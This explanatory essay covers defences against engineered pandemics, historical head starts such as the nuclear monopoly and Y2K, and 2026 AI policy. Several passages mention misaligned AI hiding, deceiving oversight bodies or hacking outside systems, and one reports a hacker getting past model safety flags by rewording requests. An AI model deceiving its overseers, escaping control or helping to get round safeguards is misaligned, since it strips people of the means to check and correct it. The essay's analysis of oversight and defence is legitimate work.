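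Some defences work against diseases nobody has seen yet, so people can install them in advance. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, recommend starting with indoor air, because the most contagious diseases tend to be airborne and people spend about 90 percent of their time indoors. An engineered disease might spread before anyone has symptoms, so waiting for an outbreak is risky. But equipment that runs every day for years has to be cheaper, safer and harder to misuse than equipment for emergencies.

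### Filters and ultraviolet light

Engineers measure clean air in equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change removes as many live germs as pumping in a roomful of clean air would. America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five an hour. People can reach this by opening windows, running a filter, or killing germs with ultraviolet light. Conventional germicidal light can hurt eyes and skin, so the lamps shine across the top of the room, above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength and appears safe to shine directly on people within the official exposure limits, though questions remain about long-term use.

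These methods do very well in controlled tests. *Exploring Far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in which far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 percent, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. Lerner and colleagues cite a study of real hospital rooms in which conventional UV lamps near the ceiling inactivated tuberculosis bacteria at a rate equivalent to 24 air changes an hour.

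Trials that count infections have been much less encouraging. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* describes the largest, which involved 91 English care homes and 1,158 residents. Researchers randomly chose 47 of the homes to run filters from September to May. Residents of those homes had just as many respiratory infections as residents of the other homes.

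In the CIDRAP News article *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, air-quality scientists said the study had hardly tested the filters. Joseph Allen of Harvard summed up the finding as "a small HEPA filter that's turned off doesn't work". Two of the scientists independently calculated that the machines were changing the air only once or twice an hour. Staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident kept switching off the nearest filter to save electricity. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20 percent of the time.

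This criticism is fair, but it doesn't strengthen the case for relying on filters. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, said its main advantage was measuring how well filters work in real care homes, where nobody makes sure they are running. A government would be wrong to assume that every filter it delivered was protecting a room. An earlier Australian trial, which Scimex covered in *HEPA-14 air filters may not slow the spread of infections*, also found no clear difference overall, although residents who completed it had fewer infections.

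Ultraviolet lamps are silent, so people have less reason to turn them off. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues fitted conventional lamps in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes and alternated six weeks on with six weeks off. Each zone averaged 3.81 infections per period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a 9 percent reduction that could easily be due to chance. An unplanned further analysis found 12 percent fewer infections per week, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it was too small to settle whether the lamps have a modest effect.

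The most striking result for far-UVC, from a Danish study of care homes, is hard to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and one that also had them in bedrooms. After adjusting for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than the ordinary homes. The home with lamps in bedrooms too had only 31 percent fewer, a difference that could be chance. The study did not assign homes at random, the home with the larger reduction also cleaned its common rooms more often than most, and one listed affiliation is the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists a completed trial, *Preventing Respiratory Viral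 Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, that compared far-UVC with placebo lights and should be a better guide.

Even effective ultraviolet lamps protect only the rooms they are in. Some of the first researchers to put them in schools found large reductions in measles, but others could not repeat the result. Later reviewers attributed the failures to pupils infecting one another elsewhere, such as on the school bus.

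MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report*, from a group that models infectious disease, simulates far-UVC lamps in schools, workplaces and leisure venues but not in homes. For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, where each case infects 2.5 others at first, lamps that were 80 percent effective and covered 80 percent of this space could not prevent an epidemic. At best they lowered its peak by about 60 percent. If the lamps had removed 64 percent of all transmission (80 percent of 80 percent), each case would have infected only 0.9 others and the epidemic would have died out, so infections at home probably sustained it. The lamps could prevent an epidemic of a milder, flu-like virus if they covered the riskiest 60 percent of the space. Choosing the riskiest rooms first mattered most when there were few lamps.

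The equipment is fairly cheap. Lerner and colleagues estimate that a home-made filter costs under $100, plus $80 to $90 a year for electricity and new filters, and that a ceiling-level ultraviolet fixture costs $900 to $1,600. Better filters in a building's own ducts are easy to fit and hard for residents to switch off, but many ventilation systems are too weak to push air through the best ones. One simulation found that upgrading them in schools reduced the risk of catching measles by only 28 to 33 percent.

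Installation takes longer. Suppose a city has 100,000 shared rooms, each needing five far-UVC lamps, as several rooms in the Danish trial did. At $500 each, the lamps would cost $250 million. If an electrician can fit one room a day, 400 electricians would finish in about a year (250 working days). Fifty such cities could also finish in a year, but they would need 20,000 electricians and 25 million lamps, and nobody makes that many lamps today. A hardening time of several years therefore seems more realistic for a whole country.

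### Spotting an unknown pathogen

Early warning gives people time to use other defences. The usual laboratory test, PCR, looks for genetic sequences that its designers chose in advance, so it can miss a disease they didn't expect. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes a new strain of mpox that started an outbreak in September 2023. Scientists took four months to identify it, and the first validated PCR test for it came out in August 2024.

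Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and computers then search them for anything suspicious. The sample can be wastewater, which contains traces of viruses from people who have not seen a doctor. Monitoring wastewater has exposed a hidden outbreak, though of a known virus. Imperial College London's *Preparing for the unknown* reports that English health authorities found polio in London's sewage in 2022, almost two decades after the UK was declared free of it.

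According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, an American wastewater sequencing network called CASPER has collected samples at 27 sites serving 13 million people, about 4 percent of the population. SecureBio (2026), which helps run the network, reports that it once detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, but SecureBio doesn't know how many cases it missed. Its fastest result so far took seven days from collecting the sample to telling local officials, and it hopes to reach five days and eventually three. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in seven days but only twofold in three.

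In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Simon Grimm, who worked for the same group, proposes a national system that would cost up to $100 million a year and take two to three years to build. Nearly half the money would pay for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports. His simulations suggest this would detect a new respiratory disease before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travellers.

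Monitoring wastewater alone could cost far more. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of detecting a COVID-like virus at one site before it had infected 0.01 percent of people. Using data from three earlier studies, they got estimates of $2 million, $8 million and over $1 billion. Adding a step that concentrates known respiratory viruses cut the first two estimates to less than $300,000, but it may make unknown viruses harder to find.

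Suppose a system raises the alarm when 0.015 percent of people have caught a disease that doubles every three days. Without any response, the disease would reach half the population in about five weeks. That is enough time to hand out equipment from a warehouse, but not to refit many buildings. Officials could also waste much of that time. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines an AI flagging an unfamiliar flu-like sequence in the sewage of three cities, and asks who would decide whether it was a laboratory contaminant or the next pandemic, and who would have the authority to act.

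### Respirators and vaccines

Respirators are the obvious thing to stockpile. A respirator is a close-fitting mask, and the common N95 type filters out at least 95 percent of airborne particles. If two people each wear one that blocks 95 percent of particles in either direction, only 0.25 percent of particles get from one person to the other. Real masks leak around the edges, so more particles get through in practice.

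Reusable rubber respirators can be stored for years. At an assumed price of $30 each, equipping 50 million workers who keep water, power, food and hospitals going would cost $1.5 billion. Manufacturing them might take a year or two, but people could use the ones they already had immediately. People can also adopt respirators quickly. In January 2021, the German state of Bavaria made them compulsory in shops and on public transport with about a week's notice. The virus kept spreading, partly because people didn't wear them at home. Lerner and colleagues expect widespread refusal if governments ask people to wear masks before an outbreak, so respirators, unlike air filters, depend on an early alarm.

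Vaccines arrive later still, because developers can't finish one for an unknown disease. After designing its COVID-19 vaccine, Moderna had to give about 30,000 volunteers two injections of vaccine or placebo, four weeks apart, and then wait for enough of them to fall ill. An international coalition called CEPI wants to cut the process to 100 days. Even that is too slow for a fast-spreading disease that nothing else restrains. If cases doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, and one case would become more than eight billion. If clean air and respirators stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be ten doublings and about 1,000 cases.

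People then have to receive the vaccine. Health workers worldwide gave around 40 million injections a day at the peak in 2021. At that pace, giving one dose to each of eight billion people would take 200 days.

### Multiplying the defences

Several measures can together stop a disease that none of them would stop alone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediately alerting infected people that they should isolate by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these reduce transmission by a factor of 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects roughly 15 people when nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8 people on average, so the disease would die out.

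That result assumes that everyone has every measure. If each measure instead reaches half of the people or places, cleaner air leaves half of transmission untouched and cuts the other half by three quarters, so 62.5 percent remains. By the same reasoning, isolation leaves 66.7 percent and stronger immunity 83.3 percent. Together, the three leave 34.7 percent, only a 2.9-fold reduction. Each case of measles would infect 5.2 people, and the disease would spread fast.

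| Share that each measure reaches | Total reduction | New infections per case, starting from 15 | Starting from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 6.1 times | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 1.6 times | 9.3 | 1.6 |

Each measure would have to reach about 97 percent of people or places to stop a disease as contagious as measles, but reaching half would just about stop a virus like the original COVID-19 strain. Partial adoption can still slow a disease it doesn't stop. At 90 percent adoption, one case of the measles-like disease would lead to about 5 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with about 760,000 with no defences. Slowing the spread this much could allow enough time to produce a vaccine.

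The table assumes that people mix at random and that the measures are independent, so that someone with clean air at work is no more likely than anyone else to isolate or to have stronger immunity. But rich cities would probably get all three measures first. If half the world had all three and the other half had none, the average number of new infections would be 7.9 instead of 5.2. If the two halves rarely met, the disease would die out in the protected half and spread widely through the other.

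Buterin's figures for full adoption are rough guesses, and the trials give little support for the first, which assumes that cleaner air would prevent three quarters of transmission everywhere, including at home. The care-home trials don't rule this out, because they measured infections instead of transmission and their equipment was weak or covered only some rooms. But they suggest that ordinary purchases of filters and lamps would fall far short.

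The threefold reduction from isolation is also hard to achieve. People with MRC-IDE's COVID-like virus are infectious for four days on average. If they are equally infectious throughout, they would have to learn of the infection within the first 32 hours and then infect nobody, including their families, to prevent two thirds of transmission. CTV News' *Rapid on-site testing at LTC homes could prevent 8000 ER visits* describes a Canadian trial of desktop PCR machines that give a result in about 35 minutes, but somebody has to suspect an infection and take a sample first. Buterin has proposed sensors that would detect infections automatically, but these are still in development.

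### Harder cases

A disease that spreads slowly and quietly would weaken some of these defences. Hardly anyone could isolate for a year, even if they can stay at home for four days. Doctors might also not notice anything unusual for a long time, and the mpox strain may have circulated undetected from as early as 2011. Sequencing is the best defence against such a disease because it doesn't depend on symptoms. Buterin doubts that the disease could reach most of the world undetected if enough places were looking. A slow disease would also leave more time to respond once it was detected, and filters and lamps would keep working in the meantime if the disease was airborne.

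Several releases at once would put the most strain on vaccines. If factories can make 100 million doses a month and split them evenly among five diseases, they can make only 20 million of each vaccine. Trials would also compete for volunteers and staff. Clean air and respirators work against all five diseases at no extra cost, and sequencing could find them all in the same samples. These defences therefore become more valuable as the number of diseases rises.

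These defences are least suited to mirror life. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Science, December 2024) that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that few natural predators would keep them in check. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away, and urged scientists not to try unless strong evidence showed it was safe.

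Filters trap particles by size, so they would also trap a mirror bacterium. But a bacterium that could live in soil might infect crops, animals and people outdoors, where nobody can filter the air. For now, prevention looks far more promising than protection. The estimate of a decade assumes that human scientists do the work, and AI might shorten it.

### What AI has sped up

AI is already good at the parts of this work that happen on a computer. SecureBio uses AI models to check suspicious sequences, which has cut the amount its staff must review by about 80 percent. Specialised AI models can also design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Many designs fail in laboratory tests, but a model can quickly produce more.

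If one protein design in ten attaches to its target, a laboratory that tests 40 independent designs has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that does. This could help defenders find a drug that blocks a new virus. To work as a drug, the protein must also disable the virus, survive in the body, do no serious harm and be possible to make in bulk. An AI can predict some of this, but regulators will want to see what happens in people.

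Human biology and the seasons still limit how quickly clinical trials can run. The Bristol researchers ran their trial between 2021 and 2024 and published the results in July 2026. The Australian lamp trial ran for 110 weeks, partly because researchers needed enough infections to compare. A model could have analysed either set of results in an afternoon, which would have saved some months at the end but would not have shortened the trials themselves. Larger trials could finish in one season, at greater cost. During a severe pandemic, trials would finish sooner because infections would accumulate quickly, but many people would already be ill.

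Construction has changed even less. AI can survey a building from photographs, choose where each lamp should go and order the parts, but an electrician still has to install them. Robots might eventually do this work, but they would have to be built first. So a leader with a 6-month lead could have thousands of promising drug designs but still be waiting for most of its lamps when the late entrant arrived. Governments could shorten that wait by starting installation before anyone has a lead.

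## Past head starts and what institutions do with one now

Governments could install many of these defences early, but they would have to decide to. People have sometimes had years to prepare for a known danger, and how they used that time gives some idea of what a leader and its allies might do with a few months.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American officials and scientists as obsessed with how long the monopoly would last. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, predicted it would last 20 years. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" catch up, and intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely year. Vannevar Bush and James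 Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had come much closer in September 1944, when they told the Secretary of War that a country with good scientists could reach the American position in three or four years.

In July 1948, CIA analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable one, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. A defence programme that began in July 1948 and aimed to finish by the most probable date would have planned for 60 months but had only 14. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, blames Soviet secrecy and the analysts' focus on the Soviet Union's broad intentions, which led them to pay little attention to its nuclear work.

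Soviet spying shortened the American lead on the atomic bomb. Ord (2022), in a history of the bomb's development, calls the spying on the American and British programmes a "dramatic success". The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was very nearly a copy.

The United States tried to use its nuclear lead to make the world safer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946, the first made a year before any bomb was tested. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of violators.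 The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union responded with the Gromyko Plan, under which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and settle inspection afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union, whose participation the plan needed, abstained.

Meanwhile the United States kept building bombs. Time reported that Groves asked the Senate for $500 million a year to continue until there was a workable international policy. The stockpile grew from two bombs at the end of 1945 to about 170 in 1949. An offer to disarm later can't have been very persuasive from a country arming so quickly, though Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered.

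The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested another option, which was to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The American government did not try this, much as Herd expects the owners of the first strong AI systems to hold back from a pivotal act. Its restraint turned out well because the Soviet Union also feared destruction, so each side could deter the other. A misaligned system in hiding might be much harder to deter.

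The American nuclear monopoly is a useful comparison for forecasting, theft and diplomacy, but a poor one for hardening. During those four years, there was no shield against nuclear attack to install over cities. Owning the bombs didn't help Americans invent one, whereas an aligned AI could do research on defences. The world's continued vulnerability to nuclear attack in 1949 is therefore little evidence that a leader with useful defences would fail to install them.

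The closest thing to a defence that the United States could install in time was a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pushed for one, and the Air Force took on the job in 1947. The full network was still unfinished when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris five days after the explosion. The United States set up a federal civil defence agency only in the winter of 1950–51, more than a year after its nuclear monopoly had ended.

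### After COVID-19

In the July 2025 discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Yudkowsky argued that people do not build defences even after a disaster. He wrote that COVID-19 had not led to governments shutting down gain-of-function research (making a virus more dangerous in order to study it), "let alone massive investment in fast preemptive defenses".

His point about research was already partly out of date. On May 5, 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in China and in other countries with weak oversight, and to pause it at home until officials wrote a new policy. Officials had 120 days to write it and missed the deadline. The domestic pause also covered only government-funded work. An earlier American pause on funding for some influenza and coronavirus experiments lasted from 2014 to 2017. So governments do restrict this research,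 but not yet for long. Scientists and intelligence agencies also still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, which makes the lack of a permanent ban weaker evidence that governments ignore disasters.

Yudkowsky's point about investment is better supported. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, and Congress never provided most of it. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. On those figures, the plan would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of another such pandemic by 0.4 percentage points.

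The government has since cut some of what it did fund. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that developers can redesign fastest. It put $500 million into a vaccine programme based on an older method. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

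Other governments kept more of their promises, though their efforts are still far from massive. In 2023 the European Commission signed contracts to keep factories ready to make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year, enough to give everyone in the European Union one dose in about 17 months. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the hardest part, how to share germ samples and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

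The American reversals matter to the dispute because a defence has to last until the late entrant arrives. By the end of the 2009 flu pandemic, the American national stockpile had handed out most of its N95 respirators, and officials had not fully replaced them when COVID-19 began. People who install filters and lamps during a scare may stop maintaining them a few years later, and a patient attacker could wait until they do.

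### The Year 2000 repairs

Preparation went better in the late 1990s. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read the year 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate pensions, reject valid bank cards or shut down machinery. Programmers expanded the dates to four digits or changed the programs to treat low numbers as years in the 2000s. They set the clocks on test machines forward to see what broke. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect companies that shared information about their repairs, because many feared lawsuits.

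Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. A ground station that processed American spy-satellite pictures failed for several hours, and a British hospital laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin thinks much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems. Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist who worked on the repairs, thinks they prevented serious failures. Defenders add that the countries that spent less also relied less on computers, and often used products that American suppliers had already fixed. If that is right, it's encouraging for a leader, since repairing a few widely used products would protect many people who did nothing themselves.

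The Year 2000 problem was unusually easy to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, a company that ignored the problem risked its own payroll, and programmers could test their fixes by setting a clock forward. A misaligned AI that arrives late could look for another weakness after defenders fix the first, and they have no comparable way to test what it will try.

Counting these cases as one success in three would hardly narrow down how often institutions prepare well. Exactly one success in three cases would turn up about 24 percent of the time if institutions prepared well only one time in ten, and about 19 percent of the time if they did so seven times in ten. The cases also aren't a random sample. People remember failures, a disaster that quiet preparation prevented may leave nothing to write about, and a disaster that killed everyone would have left no one to record it.

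### Delays and promises in 2026

AI developers have begun to give defenders small head starts on purpose. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks, which is unusual for a developer that trails the leaders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But at the rate maintainers had been patching the flaws Anthropic reported, they would fix only about 50 in two weeks. Z.ai had also added to the danger by training GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities.

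The American government has mostly asked companies to police themselves. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

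The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now promised to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

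The second deadline comes about four months after the signing. By then, given their usual lag, open-weight models should roughly match the closed models that were on sale at the signing. The commitments could help a leader find out whether its own systems are aligned, which is very important. But they don't require anyone to repair a water company's controllers, and no Chinese developer has signed.

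Anthropic gave up more when it decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. The AI Futures Project estimates a small median gain of 2 to 3 days, but this measures only the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. If the delay also improves security enough to prevent one theft like Fuchs's, it could preserve months of the leader's head start.

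Waiting before using each new model for research seems to gain more time. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown.

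Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its supply of chips. The United States took a similar position in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, offering cooperation while keeping its advantage in the meantime. China may find Amodei's approach as unattractive as the Soviet Union found that plan. The White House has at least taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war.

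### Restricting models or repairing the world

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can need several years to act, and he thinks even the government's recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. He admits that earlier laws might have missed their target because nobody knew what form the risks would take. For that reason, Anthropic until recently asked mainly for laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. He now wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would check every very large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed.

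The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that keeping strong models away from bad actors diverts money and attention from patching and resilience. Its best evidence is the federal budget. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered a clearinghouse to screen selected models for up to 30 days before release, but his administration had proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from CISA, the agency that helps American organisations defend their computers. The order also told agencies to give priority to defending government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), though the Stimson Center considers the order's provisions on security practice vague.

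In late June the Stimson Center expected an open model with the abilities of Mythos within a year, but GLM-5.3 was available in a little over two months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has one on a desktop computer. He describes a fairly unskilled hacker who used two American models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten of his requests, and he got around the flags by rewording the requests.

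Restriction and resilience compete for money, but they can also work together. Project Glasswing restricted access to a model so that defenders could make repairs first, and Mozilla used the time very well. The Stimson Center's criticism applies most strongly to a government that uses restrictions to gain time but cuts the budget for using that time. Resilience also has limits, and restriction may be the only option against a danger with no good defence, such as mirror life or the atomic bomb in 1945.

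### What hardened institutions would look like

Governments can act quickly when they have the authority, though Amodei's complaint about slow policy is fair for legislation. On June 12, 2026, Amazon told the White House about a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to the Stimson Center, the government responded by barring all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from the rest, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including people who used them for defence. A narrower rule, written beforehand, could have dealt with the bypass without taking the models away from those defenders.

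Defenders also need legal permission to act on other people's computers. Uren reports that Canada's main intelligence service obtained a court warrant to remove hostile software from Canadians' servers, home routers and smart devices. In another operation, Dutch police removed backdoors from nearly 15,000 websites. A hunt for copies of a misaligned system would need similar warrants in many countries within hours, so legislators would have to set the conditions for these warrants in advance and keep judges on call. One operation would rarely be enough. Three criminal networks that police had disrupted came back within three to six months.

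In medicine, Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept in place of some slow tests. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he notes that reforming it could help defend against biological attack.

Fast decisions based on bad advice are dangerous. Groves had enormous authority on the bomb, and his forecast was wrong by about 16 years. Officials who ask an AI developer how far ahead it is, or whether its systems are aligned, need someone independent to check the answer. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei's proposal for resident outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees would make such warnings harder to suppress. Officials could also consult AI systems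 from several developers, though systems with similar training may share the same mistakes. Publishing the rules would help outsiders find errors in them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House was keeping its framework for evaluating models private, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling".

Spreading control among several bodies protects against a system that captures or deceives one of them. The Stimson Center worries that restrictions will leave a few companies and agencies in charge of the strongest AI. Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons so that no one could use a drone army to seize power. But if all the bodies have to agree before any of them acts, an attacker gains time.

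A government could instead require all of these bodies to agree before giving an AI system lasting new powers, and let any one of them order a halt. Suppose a misaligned system has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of five bodies independently. It would fool all five only once in 100,000 attempts. But if each body also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe system, at least one would object 41 percent of the time. Halts would therefore have to be short and cause little disruption, or governments would soon abolish the power to order them.
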